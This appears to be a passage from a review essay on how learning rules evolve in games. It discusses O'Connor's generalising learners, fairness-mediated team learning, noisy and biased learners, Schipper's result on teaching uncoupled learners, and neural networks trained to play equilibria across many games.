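Unlike a GRL learner, this program has no built-in limit on its performance. Sherstov and Stone prove that learners with different breadths can represent exactly the same estimates, so breadth may delay accuracy but doesn't prevent it. The program compares each outcome with its prediction and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the error. Once its predictions are right, the average error is zero, so on average there is no correction to spread. The urn rule makes no predictions and adds balls after every payoff, however familiar, so its spillover never ends.

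In O'Connor's two-state game, an error-correcting learner would reach exact estimates for any α below 1 if it kept trying both acts in both states. The permanent ceiling therefore comes from combining generalisation with the urn rule. O'Connor's statement that generalised learning cannot lead to an ESS is too broad, but her point about speed doesn't depend on it.

Animals may well be closer to the error-correcting kind. According to Livesey and McLaren (2009), models that combine generalisation with learning from prediction errors closely fit how animals respond to a range of stimuli after learning to tell some of them apart.

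An urn learner would have more trouble switching from generalising to discriminating. If it generalised with α = 0.1 for 1,000 rounds and then stopped, the misplaced balls would still be in its urns. Ignoring luck, it would need about 12,000 more rounds to reduce its error rate from 16% to 5%. A fading memory, like the one in Harley's own rule, would remove the old balls sooner.

However the learner corrects itself, it needs enough time for the correction to be worthwhile. In the estimation example, separate estimates overtake blocks of ten only after about 91,000 samples. If the problem changed every 1,000 samples, a learner that chose the best breadth at each moment would never get as far as treating every state separately. O'Connor makes the related point that animals which eventually learn to discriminate may still spend much of their lives away from equilibrium. A rule that generalises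 first therefore removes the conflict with Harley when problems last a long time, but does little to reduce it when they are short.

### Errors near the boundaries

The errors that remain after generalisation should cluster where the correct response changes. *The Evolution of Vagueness* (O'Connor 2013), which introduced GRL, studies this in a two-player game. A sender sees the state and sends one of a few signals, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act. Both earn more the closer the act is to the state. If the states are temperatures and the signals are "hot" and "cold", the best strategy is for the sender to divide the temperatures into two equal ranges with a sharp border, and for the receiver to respond to each signal with the act suited to the middle of its range.

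Herrnstein learners develop fairly sharp borders between signals. GRL learners use each signal reliably in the middle of its range, but near a border they switch unpredictably between the two signals. A successful "hot" just above the border adds balls for "hot" to the urns just below it, and a successful "cold" just below adds balls for "cold" to the urns just above, so neither side ever becomes fully consistent. In the simulations, wider reinforcement curves produced wider borderline regions, which persisted through a million rounds.

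Whether generalising is worth the blur it causes again depends on how long the game runs. In a game with 200 states and 40 signals, the widest generalisers did best after 100,000 rounds, an intermediate width did best after 1 million, and narrow generalisers did best after 10 million. Fewer signals have fewer borders between them, so generalising does less harm. In a game with 1,000 states and only four signals, the widest generalisers reached 89% of the best possible payoff after a million rounds, against 41% for learners that didn't generalise.

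O'Connor uses this to explain vague words such as "bald" and "heap". The economist Barton Lipman had proved that vagueness cannot be better than precision when speaker and listener want the same thing, so a benefit of vagueness itself cannot explain why it persists. O'Connor explains it as a by-product of a fast way to learn. However, she acknowledges that a more sophisticated rule might be both fast and precise, in which case the argument for GRL may have to rest on how little thinking it requires.

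Blurred borders alone can't confirm her account, because other mechanisms also produce them. Franke, Jäger and van Rooij obtained similar patterns from agents that choose inconsistently. A better test would keep a problem fixed for a very long time. GRL learners would keep making mistakes near the borders indefinitely, whereas error-correcting learners would gradually stop making them.

### What animals do

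The biological evidence firmly establishes that animals generalise, but it is less clear why they do. Ghirlanda and Enquist find much the same patterns across species, senses and activities such as feeding and drinking. They suggest that the similarity comes either from general properties of nervous systems or from evolution having only a limited number of ways to deal with novelty. If generalisation is partly a by-product of how nervous systems work, the fact that it is so widespread is weaker evidence of selection for fast learning than it first appears.

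They also find largely the same patterns for inherited reactions as for learned ones. An animal born with a reaction doesn't have to learn it, so faster learning can't explain why that reaction extends to similar stimuli. A broader version of O'Connor's explanation could cover both, since an animal benefits from responding sensibly to something new whether it learned or inherited the original response.

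GRL matches some observed patterns better than others. Ghirlanda and Enquist report that when stimuli vary but the total amount of stimulation stays the same, responses peak close to the familiar stimulus and fall away in a bell curve. They prefer this to the exponential curve that Shepard proposed, and O'Connor cites their finding in support of her reinforcement curve. But when stimuli differ in intensity, animals often respond much more strongly to a new stimulus than to the familiar one. GRL doesn't account for this, because it reinforces neighbouring stimuli less than the one that was rewarded.

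Cheng (2002), in *Generalization and Tinbergen's four whys*, observes that Shepard's theory explains the benefit of generalising, while a full account might also cover how the behaviour evolved and how it develops in the individual. O'Connor's model addresses part of the evolutionary question by letting rules that generalise compete with one that doesn't. Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to this model. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games*, have since addressed the wider subject by letting learners' sensitivity to payoffs evolve. They study games between several players where, unlike in the approximation game, a learner's payoff depends on how the others learn.

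## The view that the other learners decide which rule is favoured

In O'Connor's approximation game, the learner's choices never change which act is best. Harley makes a similar simplification by treating the rest of the population as a fixed environment that a mutant learns about. McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024), in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, consider this the most important problem with Harley's analysis for animals that learn alongside each other. In a small, stable group, an act earns an immediate payoff and also affects what the other members learn to do next.

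In their example, five individuals repeatedly choose between two acts, and each earns one unit for every other member who chose the opposite act. If nobody learns, the symmetric equilibrium is for everyone to choose each act half the time, which earns each member 2 a round on average. Now suppose that one member always takes act 2, while the other four learn from their payoffs and take act 2 with frequency p. A learner earns an average of 3p + 1 from act 1, because the three other learners take act 2 with frequency p and the fixed member always does. It earns 3(1 − p) from act 2. The learners stop adjusting when the two payoffs are equal, at p = 1/3. On average, 4 × 2/3 of them then take act 1, so the fixed member earns about 2.67. The learners still earn 2 each, so the fixed member earns a third more than they do.

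This result compares payoffs after learning has finished, so the speed of learning does not affect it. A learner that responds accurately to its payoffs can lose because other learners can steer it.

### Selfish learning and team learning

McAvoy and colleagues study how two learners influence each other in repeated games. Their main example is the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses c and the partner gains b. With b = 2 and c = 1, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection earns 0. If only one player defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each round the game continues with probability 0.999, so it lasts 1,000 rounds on average.

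Players use memory-one strategies, which respond only to the previous round. Such a strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move, so its probabilities are all 0 or 1.

A learning rule revises these probabilities between games. McAvoy and colleagues use local search, in which the player considers shifting one probability by a random amount of up to 0.1 and judges how the new strategy would do against the partner's current one. A selfish learner adopts the change if its own payoff would rise.

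The alternative is fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL), which has two aims. Efficiency means raising the sum of the two players' payoffs, and fairness means narrowing the gap between them. At each step the learner pursues efficiency with probability

ω = exp(−(π₁ − π₂)² / 2σ²),

and otherwise pursues fairness, where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' payoffs and σ is the learner's tolerance of inequality. With σ = 0.1, the value used for the donation game, a learner whose payoff equals its partner's always pursues efficiency. If the gap is 0.1, it does so 61% of the time, and if the gap is 0.3, only 1% of the time.

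McAvoy and colleagues started 100,000 pairs of players from random strategies and let each pair learn until neither player had accepted a change for 10,000 steps. When both players were selfish learners, about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation and the great majority in mutual defection. When one player used FMTL and the other was a selfish learner, most pairs ended up cooperating.

This happens because a selfish learner will cooperate if its partner makes cooperation profitable. Suppose an FMTL learner cooperates with probability 0.8 after its partner cooperates and 0.2 after its partner defects. Each time the partner cooperates, it gives up 1 and raises its chance of receiving 2 in the next round by 0.6, which is worth 1.2. The partner therefore earns 0.6 a round by always cooperating and 0.4 by always defecting. In general, the partner earns more by cooperating if the difference between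 the two probabilities is greater than c/b, ignoring the small chance that the game ends.

A selfish learner facing a defector has no reason to adopt such a strategy, because cooperating lowers its own payoff. An FMTL learner accepts that loss when payoffs are equal, because the pair's total rises. Fairness then limits how far the partner can exploit it. While the partner defects, the FMTL learner in the example earns −0.2 and the partner earns 0.4, so cooperating less after defection narrows the gap. Once the partner cooperates, the FMTL learner earns 1.2 and the partner 0.6, so cooperating more after cooperation narrows the gap. Both changes make cooperation more attractive to the partner.

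Neither efficiency nor fairness works as a learner's only aim. Learners that pursued only efficiency tended to cooperate unconditionally while their selfish partners defected, and those that pursued only fairness ended up with equal but low payoffs. A rule that combined fairness with selfishness did about as well as selfish learning.

### Few updates or many

To see which rule spreads, McAvoy and colleagues pair learners at random and use the replicator equation. Let a(F, S) be the payoff to an FMTL learner with a selfish partner after n learning steps, and likewise for the other pairings. If FMTL learners make up a share x of the population, their share grows when

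x [a(F, F) − a(S, F)] + (1 − x) [a(F, S) − a(S, S)] > 0.

While FMTL is rare, the second bracket is almost all that matters. It compares an FMTL learner with a selfish learner when each has a selfish partner. In the donation game, the signs of the two brackets change as n grows.

| Learning steps | FMTL's payoff relative to selfish learning, with a selfish partner | The same, with an FMTL partner | Outcome |
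|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Lower | Lower | Selfish learning takes over |
| About 20 to 60 | Lower | Higher | Depends on the starting shares |
| More than about 60 | Higher | Higher | FMTL takes over |

After a few steps, an FMTL learner has begun to lose reward by cooperating, and its selfish partner has not yet responded. A little later, two FMTL learners cooperate well enough that a selfish learner replacing one of them would earn less. But a lone FMTL learner among selfish ones still earns less than they do, so the rule spreads only if it is already fairly common. For example, if FMTL earned 0.1 less than selfish learning with selfish partners and 0.3 more with FMTL partners, it would need a starting share above 25% to spread. By about step 60, selfish partners have learned that cooperating increases their reward, and even a rare FMTL learner does better than the selfish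 majority.

The selfish member of a mixed pair never earns less than its FMTL partner in any game McAvoy and colleagues studied. Selfish learning can still die out, because under the replicator equation a rule spreads only if its average payoff exceeds the population average. When FMTL is rare, most selfish learners have selfish partners, and if only 6% of those pairs end up cooperating, the average payoff to selfish learners is close to zero.

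These are payoffs at step n only, so FMTL would need more than 60 steps if selection acted on the average over all n steps. Each step also follows a whole repeated game, so 60 steps amount to about 60,000 rounds if the players play every game out. A horizon that seems short in this model would therefore be long for an urn learner.

In a long repeated game, two unconditional defectors are at a Nash equilibrium, and so are two cooperators who would each retaliate against defection. Harley's claim that selection favours rules which reach equilibrium doesn't determine whether it favours selfish learning or FMTL, because both reach one. The short horizon favours the rule whose equilibrium is worse for everyone.

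### Where selfish learning survives

McAvoy and colleagues find the same progression in all their variants of the prisoner's dilemma and in the stag hunt, where two players do best by cooperating but each would rather defect if the other does. In some games taking turns is the efficient pattern, and pairs with an FMTL learner reach that too. In one such game, mutual cooperation paid 1 each and alternating paid an average of 1.25. More than 99% of pairs of selfish learners settled on mutual cooperation, while more than 99% of pairs with one FMTL learner reached 1.25.

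FMTL can fail to take over where selfish pairs already reach the highest total payoff. In the "hero" game, players do best if one cooperates and the other defects, though they disagree about who should do which. Selfish learners usually settle on one of these arrangements, leaving one player permanently better off. FMTL learners take turns, which is fairer but no more productive, and the replicator equation responds only to a rule's average payoff. Selfish learning can also survive in snowdrift games where taking turns pays more than mutual cooperation. (A snowdrift game has the same structure as Hawk–Dove, in that each player wants to do the opposite of the other.)

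The comparison somewhat favours FMTL, because McAvoy and colleagues chose σ separately for most games to maximise FMTL's payoff against selfish learners, although they report similar results with a single value of 0.25. More importantly, the simulations include only two competing rules. They show that FMTL can displace selfish learning, but they don't test whether a third rule could displace FMTL.

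They also reanalysed an experiment in which people played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a computer program without being told so. In both main treatments, players gained a third of a cent for every cent that their cooperation added to the program's payoff, so selfish learning predicts the same rise in cooperation in both. A player who cooperated fully earned as much as the "generous" program but far less than the "extortionate" one. Players cooperated in 31% of the first three rounds in both treatments. In the last three rounds, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program and 33% with the extortionate one.

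Only 28 people took part in those two treatments, and fairness is one of several possible motives. Someone trying to teach a greedy opponent to behave better would also refuse to cooperate. The difference disappeared when people knew in advance that they were playing a program, which fits either explanation.

### When noise is an advantage

A learner can also influence its partner by responding less reliably to payoffs. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, let a randomly chosen player compare its current payoff π with the payoff π′ it would get from its other act, and switch with probability

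1 / (1 + exp(−β(π′ − π))).

The sensitivity β measures how strongly payoffs affect choices. If β is 0, the player decides by a coin toss, and if β is very large, it always moves to the better act. One would expect selection to keep raising β, because more sensitive learners are better at identifying good acts.

Their snowdrift example shows why it may not. If one player defects while the other cooperates, the defector earns 1.5 and the cooperator 0.1. Mutual cooperation pays 1 each and mutual defection 0. Each player therefore prefers the equilibrium in which the other cooperates. The formulas give these long-run average payoffs for learners with sensitivities of 2 and 16:

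| Own sensitivity | Partner's sensitivity 2 | Partner's sensitivity 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.735 |
| 16 | 0.628 | 0.727 |

A noisy learner (β = 2) with a sensitive partner (β = 16) earns 0.735, while the partner earns 0.628. When the noisy learner is the one cooperating, it earns only 0.1, so it loses little by defecting. Each time it considers defecting, it has a 45% chance of doing so. Both players then earn 0, and the sensitive partner will probably respond by cooperating, which moves the pair to the noisy learner's preferred equilibrium. The reverse move is less likely because a noisy learner that is already earning 1.5 has more to lose by switching.

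When β evolves in this game, it settles at 5.58, where neither noisier nor more sensitive mutants can invade. Two learners with that sensitivity spend about 24% of their time away from either equilibrium of the one-round game, and this share never falls. O'Connor's generalisers also stop short of equilibrium, but they make errors in exchange for learning quickly. Couto and colleagues score learners only on long-run payoffs and do not penalise greater sensitivity, so in their model selection favours errors because of their effect on the partner.

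The result depends on the game. Sensitivity reaches a stable finite value in every snowdrift game where a player loses less by leaving the worse equilibrium than by leaving the better one. In most prisoner's dilemmas it rises without limit, and average payoffs fall as players become better at defecting. In the stag-hunt example, the population first approaches a sensitivity of 3.01 and then splits into two groups, one choosing almost at random and the other nearly always taking the best reply. The split occurs only when defecting is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. In that case, two sensitive players tend to get stuck in mutual defection, and a noisier player sometimes leads a pair out of it.

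Couto and colleagues also tested four other learning rules, including two kinds of reinforcement learning. The details differed a good deal between rules, but under each rule, selection held sensitivity at a finite value in some games. The researchers found similar patterns in groups of three.

### When accurate learning loses to biased learning

A bias towards one act can benefit the learner more than noise, which affects all choices alike. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* (McNamara, Houston and Leimar, 2021) showed this with animals that estimate the average reward from each of two acts and usually take the one with the higher estimate.

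In one of their cases, groups of ten play repeated Hawk–Dove contests over food worth 2, and losing a fight subtracts 4 from the payoff. The accurate learners reach equilibrium, with about half of the group mostly playing Hawk and half mostly playing Dove. With five Hawks and five Doves, a Hawk averages 0.67 per contest and a Dove 0.44. No Dove gains by switching, because a sixth Hawk would average only 0.33. Even when the learning rule works as it should, it leaves half of its users with the worse role.

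Suppose a mutant learns as if the food were worth more than it is. It keeps playing Hawk when an accurate learner would stop. Its opponents then earn less from playing Hawk, so they learn to play Dove more often, and the mutant benefits. In the simulations, overvaluation spreads through the population, lowering average payoffs, and settles at a stable level. At that level, most animals would earn slightly more per contest as Doves, given what the others are doing. An animal that switched wouldn't keep this gain, because the others would respond by playing Hawk more.

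Under the selected rule, behaviour therefore does not reach equilibrium for the true payoffs, even though an accurate rule was available and did reach it. The effect weakens in larger groups because each animal has less influence on what the others experience, and the bias nearly vanishes in groups of 50.

In the later model by McNamara and colleagues, there may be no single best bias. A learner gains by differing from the others in its group, so mutants with more extreme biases in either direction can invade. They simulated a foraging game in which animals either search for food or scrounge from those that find it. With asexual reproduction, selection produced three inherited types. One overvalued scrounged food, another overvalued food it had found itself, and a third had little bias and took whichever role the group left open. The population could not split in this way with sexual reproduction.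 The pressure towards extremes was also very weak in the Hawk–Dove game, so such splits are unlikely to be universal.

### Learning from payoffs not received

Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *A model for the evolution of reinforcement learning in fluctuating games*, ask whether selection favours animals that can work out what they would have earned by acting differently. Their animals face a mixture of games, drawn from the prisoner's dilemma, Hawk–Dove and a coordination game. A rule's score is its average payoff over the whole period, so early payoffs count, unlike in Harley's argument.

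An animal has a motivation for each act, which works roughly like a running average. After a round, act a receives a credit of

[γ + (1 − γ) I(a)] × π(a),

where π(a) is what the act earned or would have earned, and I(a) is 1 if the animal took the act and 0 if it didn't. If γ = 0, this is trial-and-error learning, which credits only the act taken. If γ = 1, it is hypothetical reinforcement, which credits every act with the payoff it would have brought.

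Hypothetical reinforcement uses more information than trial-and-error learning, and Dridi and Lehmann assume that using it carries no penalty. It tends to win when animals meet a new random partner in each round, although trial-and-error learners sometimes persist at a low frequency. But trial-and-error learning can win when the animal keeps the same partner, particularly if the two can gain by cooperating.

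The donation game suggests why. When both partners cooperate, hypothetical reinforcement credits cooperation with 1 and defection with 2. When both defect, it credits cooperation with −1 and defection with 0. Defection gets 1 more in both cases, so the animal learns to defect. Trial-and-error learning credits only the choice the animal made, so it leaves out the 2 that a cooperator could have earned by defecting. If the partners mostly make the same choice, each animal finds that cooperating earned it about 1 and defecting about 0, and both can go on cooperating. The payoff that hypothetical reinforcement assigns to the other choice is correct for a single round, but it doesn't include the effect of the partner's reaction.

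Earlier studies cited by Dridi and Lehmann reach different conclusions about which kind of rule should win. Josephson (2008) found that rules which use hypothetical payoffs are stable most of the time. Hamblin and Giraldeau (2009) found that Harley's relative payoff sum can be evolutionarily stable in a game of searching and scrounging, the kind of game in which McNamara and colleagues find that biases evolve. The findings can all be correct, since a rule is stable only against the rivals included in the model.

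### Teaching a learner

Schipper avoids this dependence on particular rivals by studying a whole class of rules. A learning rule is uncoupled if it may use the player's own payoffs and everything both players have done, but not the opponent's payoffs. The urn rule is uncoupled, as are most rules an animal could plausibly use. Other theorists had already found uncoupled rules that lead to a Nash equilibrium in every finite game when all players use them. Schipper asks whether a player would have any reason to adopt such a rule. His main proof needs only games that have an equilibrium in definite acts.

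To answer this, he imagines a larger game in which players choose learning rules, and each player's payoff is their long-run average payoff per round, averaged over all the games the players might face. He proves that no uncoupled rule that leads to equilibrium in all finite games is part of a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. If your opponent uses such a rule, you can do better by using something else.

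The proof starts with two games between Rowena and Colin, who could be rival firms choosing how much to produce. Colin's payoffs are the same in both games.

| Rowena's output | Colin's output | Rowena's payoff, game 1 | Rowena's payoff, game 2 | Colin's payoff, both games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Low | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Medium | Medium | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| High | Low | 17 | 15 | 7 |
| High | Medium | 14 | 9 | 6 |

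In game 1, high output is better for Rowena whatever Colin does. His best reply is low output, so the only equilibrium is high output for her and low output for him. In game 2, medium output is always better for her, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose medium, which earns her 13. If Rowena plays game 2 as she would have played game 1, Colin cannot tell the two games apart, because his rule cannot use her payoffs. He learns to choose low output, and she earns 15.

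The general proof extends this trick to almost every two-player game with an equilibrium in definite acts. Rowena first works out her leader's payoff, which is the most she could get if she committed to one act and Colin then chose his best reply. Her payoffs can always be changed, while Colin's stay the same, so that this act is her best choice whatever he does. If she behaves as though she had the changed payoffs, Colin's rule leads him to the reply she wants. Apart from rare ties, the leader's payoff is never below her equilibrium payoff, and in some games it is higher, so teaching raises her payoff on average.

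Schipper's result still holds if the players face only games with two acts each, or only other classes of games in which simple learning is known to work well. It fails in games where each player can find the equilibrium by ruling out acts that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, which is such a game, a learner that is certain to end up defecting cannot be taught to cooperate, so Schipper's teacher gains nothing. FMTL succeeds against selfish learners in McAvoy's model because those learners revise strategies for the repeated game, where cooperation can be a best reply. Schipper's result also fails in games of common interest, where one outcome is best for both players and neither wants to lead the other away from it.

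### What is left of Harley's argument

Schipper interprets the result in evolutionary terms. If a population uses an uncoupled rule that always leads to equilibrium, a mutant that teaches can earn more than the residents and invade. Reaching equilibrium in every game can therefore make a rule unstable, because it makes the rule's users predictable. This undermines Harley's conclusion even if we grant him that only long-run payoffs count.

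However, a rule can invade a population of learners without replacing them. Suppose learners play the Hawk–Dove game from the earlier illustration of Harley's argument, but meet the same partner repeatedly. In each pair of learners, one settles on Hawk and earns 4 while the other settles on Dove and earns 2, for an average of 3. A mutant that always plays Hawk earns 4 against a learner, because the learner learns to play Dove, but two such mutants earn only 1 each when they meet. If mutants make up a share h of the population, they average 4 − 3h and learners average 3 − h, so the mutants stop spreading when they reach half the population. Learners that reach equilibrium survive alongside individuals that never learn, but the population's average payoff has fallen from 3 to 2.5.

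Teaching also needs repeated contact, because an animal that meets a different member of a large population each time has almost no influence on what its next opponent will do. Harley's simplification is reasonable in that case, and the group-size results from McNamara's models support it.

Teaching also takes time. If Rowena insists on high output in game 2, she earns 9 a round instead of 13 until Colin gives way, and 15 from then on. If he takes d rounds to give way, her total exceeds what she would have earned at equilibrium only if the game lasts more than 3d rounds. Schipper's limiting payoffs leave out this early loss. A short horizon therefore protects learners that head for the one-round equilibrium from being taught, whereas in O'Connor's model, which has a single learner, a long horizon favours the learner that reaches equilibrium.

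There is some evidence that people can teach in this way. Schipper describes an experiment in which people played a two-firm game against a computer that always chose the best reply to their last move. At equilibrium each side would have earned 1,296 a round, and a leader would have earned 1,458. One participant found a repeating cycle of four outputs that earned more than the leader's payoff. A single participant is weak evidence of a general ability. Animals would need a simpler way to get the same effect, such as the inherited biases in McNamara's models.

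Some rules outside the uncoupled class are harder to exploit. Schipper gives the example of imitating whoever earned the most in the last round, which is very simple but requires seeing what others earn. This rule resists manipulation even by sophisticated opponents, and a learner using a noisy version of it can manipulate uncoupled learners in some economic games. But it doesn't always lead to a Nash equilibrium, and Schipper leaves open whether any simple rule can always lead to one while being immune to teaching.

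## Can a rule that generalises across games also play equilibrium?

O'Connor's generalisers stop short of the ESS, but they play each game for at least a thousand rounds. The pressure to generalise is greatest when an agent never meets the same game twice and only its first move counts. Players then can't find an equilibrium by repeating the game, which is the usual explanation of how they reach one, and can only apply what they have learned from other games.

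*Deep Learning Across Games* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2024) cites evidence that equilibrium can predict how people play a game even the first time they encounter it. But *Evolutionary stable solution concepts for initial play* (Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé, 2019) cites experiments in which beginners depart systematically from equilibrium.

### When telling games apart is costly

*Learning across games* (Mengel, 2012) studies agents who face many games and sort them into categories. Finer categories have the drawback of requiring more reasoning, so agents learn both how to sort the games and how to play them.

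Suppose two games are equally common, and an agent that puts them in the same category plays them both the same way. A player's payoffs are:

| Own act | Other player's act | Payoff in game 1 | Payoff in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 2 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 0 |

In game 1, defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In game 2, cooperating earns 3 more whatever the other player does. For agents that put both games in a single category, cooperating earns 1 more on average, so they learn to cooperate in both, although mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium in game 1.

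An agent that told the games apart could defect in game 1 and earn an extra 0.5 per game on average. An agent therefore keeps the single category only if the payoff deducted for finer sorting is larger than that. But if everyone told the games apart, mutual defection would replace mutual cooperation in game 1, and the average payoff would drop from 4 to 3 even before the deduction for reasoning.

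This example needs a substantial reasoning cost. Mengel's more surprising result is that learning across games can destabilise strict Nash equilibria even if the cost is arbitrarily small, and even if players distinguish all the games once behaviour is stable. One reason small costs can matter is that the same act may be best in two games. Telling those games apart then doesn't raise a player's payoff, so any cost is a reason to stop doing it. An earlier version, Mengel's *Learning Across Games* (2008), reports that learning across games can also stabilise mixed equilibria in coordination games with two acts per player.

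Mengel's model can also explain how people behave in the traveller's dilemma. Two travellers who have lost their luggage each claim between 2 and 100 dollars. The airline pays both the lower claim, but takes 2 dollars from whoever claimed more and gives 2 dollars to whoever claimed less. Each traveller does best by claiming a dollar less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2. In experiments, people claim much more than the minimum when the penalty is small.

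### Programs that students wrote and programs that evolved

Selten, Abbink, Buchta and Sadrieh (2003) asked students on an economics course to write their rules as computer programs. As Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé describe the experiment, each program had to choose an act in any 3×3 game, meaning a two-player game in which each player has three acts. The programs competed in several contests of 500,000 random games, and the students revised them after each contest.

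Over the term, the programs increasingly played pure equilibria, in which each player has a definite act. If a game had several, they tended to play the one with the highest joint payoff. If it had none, most followed a chain of best replies, starting with a guess about the opponent's act, then taking the best reply to it, the opponent's best reply to that, and so on for a few steps.

Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé replaced the students with an evolutionary process. Each of 2,000 agents has two programs of at most 32 machine instructions. One program scores an act as a reply to a given act by the opponent, and the other combines the two players' scores into a score for the pair of acts. The agent plays its own act from the pair with the highest score.

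In each of 100,000 iterations, every agent plays 1,000 random games with 2 to 10 acts per player against random opponents. Fifty small tournaments then replace the programs of low earners with recombined and sometimes mutated copies of those of high earners. Ten new games also replace old ones each iteration, so a run uses about a million games. The agents have no memory of particular games beyond what their programs contain.

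In games with exactly one pure equilibrium, both players chose the equilibrium acts 83.8% of the time, averaged over 100 runs. An agent that knew how the population played every game and always took the best reply would have earned 8% more than the evolved programs.

The departures from equilibrium follow a pattern. For each pair of acts, a typical program adds up what a player would lose by switching to each of its other acts. It then multiplies the two players' sums, if both are positive, and chooses the pair with the highest product. Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé illustrate this with a symmetric game of three acts, A, B and C, in which A is best whatever the opponent does.

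- If both players choose B, each earns 10. Switching to A would earn 11 and switching to C would earn 0, so the sum is (10 − 11) + (10 − 0) = 9.
- If both choose A, each earns 1. Switching to B would earn 0 and switching to C would earn −2, so the sum is (1 − 0) + (1 + 2) = 4.

All the evolved programs cooperate by choosing B. They do so because C is available, even though no sensible player would choose it. Without C, the sums would be −1 for B and 1 for A, and the programs would choose A, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma.

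In a traveller's dilemma with claims from 4 to 11, all the programs make the highest claim if the penalty is below 2 and the lowest if it is above 2. People also claim less when the penalty is larger, but their claims change much less abruptly.

In the ultimatum game, the evolved programs play a Nash equilibrium that fails a stricter standard called subgame perfection. One player proposes how to divide 5 dollars, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The programs offer 2 dollars and accept 2 or more, so the responder gets 40%, close to the average offer in experiments with people. This is a Nash equilibrium because a proposer facing such a responder can't gain by offering more or less. But it depends on the responder refusing 1 dollar and getting nothing, and subgame perfection rules out threats that would hurt the player who carries them out.

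The programs can seem fair, and Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé explain this without appealing to a concern for fairness. Players tend to lose more by switching when their payoffs are high, so a program that balances what the two players would lose by switching often also balances their payoffs.

### Why equilibrium players did not take over

Such short programs can do better at finding equilibria. Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé ran the process another 100 times with one technical change, which made adding up losses harder for a program to discover. The agents still added losses in 48 runs, but in 46 others they played the equilibrium at least 99% of the time in games with one pure equilibrium. The programs in those 46 runs multiplied the losses in a way that prevented a pair of acts from getting a positive score if even one switch was profitable.

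These Nash players earned less than the agents that add, and less than half as much in games without a pure equilibrium. When Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé kept the technical change but removed every act that is worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does, 81 of 100 runs produced agents that add and one produced Nash players.

They also calculated what would happen if agents from the original runs met agents that always play the equilibrium. In games with one pure equilibrium, the average payoffs were:

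| Own rule | Against evolved programs | Against equilibrium players |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 9.09 | 7.51 |
| Equilibrium player | 7.76 | 8.69 |

Neither rule can invade the other when rare. Under the replicator equation, the evolved programs would take over if they started with more than about 47% of the population. Harley's argument requires a mutant that plays equilibrium to earn more than residents that don't, but here the mutant earns about 15% less. An equilibrium act is guaranteed to be the best reply only if the opponent also plays the equilibrium, and in about one game in six, at least one of two residents doesn't.

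### Networks that copy equilibria and networks that reduce regret

Early work with neural networks suggested that equilibrium was too hard to learn from examples. Sgroi and Zizzo (2009) trained networks on the equilibria of known 3×3 games and then tested them on new ones. The networks chose the equilibrium about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choice. Their choices were closer to two simpler rules. One is to choose the act with the highest total payoff across the opponent's possible acts, and the other is to choose the best reply to an opponent who does this.

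Condorelli and Furlan train two networks together, one for each player, without giving them equilibria to copy. Each is a standard fully connected network that takes all the game's payoffs as input (eight numbers for a 2×2 game, 18 for a 3×3 game) and returns a probability for each act. Every game in training is new. After each one, gradient descent adjusts each network's weights to reduce the square of its regret. Regret here is the difference between what the network's best act would have earned against the opponent's strategy and what its own strategy earned.

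After a billion games, the networks were tested on about 130,000 new ones. The measure was the larger of the two players' regrets, as a fraction of that player's payoff range.

| Type of game | Trained networks | Random play |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 with a pure equilibrium | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 2×2 with only a mixed equilibrium | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 3×3 with a pure equilibrium | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 3×3 with only a mixed equilibrium | 0.03 | 0.19 |

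In nearly all 2×2 games and most 3×3 games whose only equilibrium is pure, the networks play that equilibrium exactly. They learn to do this early in training. Mixed equilibria are harder because finding one means solving a system of equations, while finding a pure equilibrium only requires comparing payoffs. In matching pennies, where the equilibrium is to choose each act half the time, a trained network chose them 51% and 49% of the time.

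The networks can't have memorised the answers, since the chance of the same game appearing twice was practically zero. Condorelli and Furlan also trained networks on selected quarters of the space of games and tested them on the rest. These networks played almost as well as the main ones, as long as the training games were varied enough.

A rule that generalises across games can still play equilibrium. O'Connor's learner spreads reinforcement over a fixed distance, whether or not the same act is right in the neighbouring states. A network can learn which differences between games matter, but these networks needed a billion games to learn this.

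### Which equilibrium they choose

Many games have more than one equilibrium. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed choosing between them by risk dominance. In a 2×2 game with two strict pure equilibria, a player who switches alone from either equilibrium loses some payoff. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two players' losses is larger.

In one version of the stag hunt, two hunters who cooperate earn 1 each, a hunter who hunts alone earns x, and one who tries to cooperate while the other hunts alone earns nothing. A hunter who leaves the cooperative equilibrium loses 1 − x, and one who leaves the equilibrium in which both hunt alone loses x. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two hunters' losses. These products are (1 − x)² for cooperating and x² for hunting alone, so hunting alone is risk-dominant if x is greater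 than 0.5. At x = 0.6, both hunters would earn more by cooperating, but cooperating is riskier for a hunter who is unsure what the other will do.

Condorelli and Furlan's networks choose the risk-dominant equilibrium in almost all 2×2 games with several equilibria, and in 76% of such 3×3 games under Harsanyi and Selten's extended definition. Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé's programs also choose the risk-dominant equilibrium in the stag hunt. The exception is the students' programs, which tend towards the highest joint payoff.

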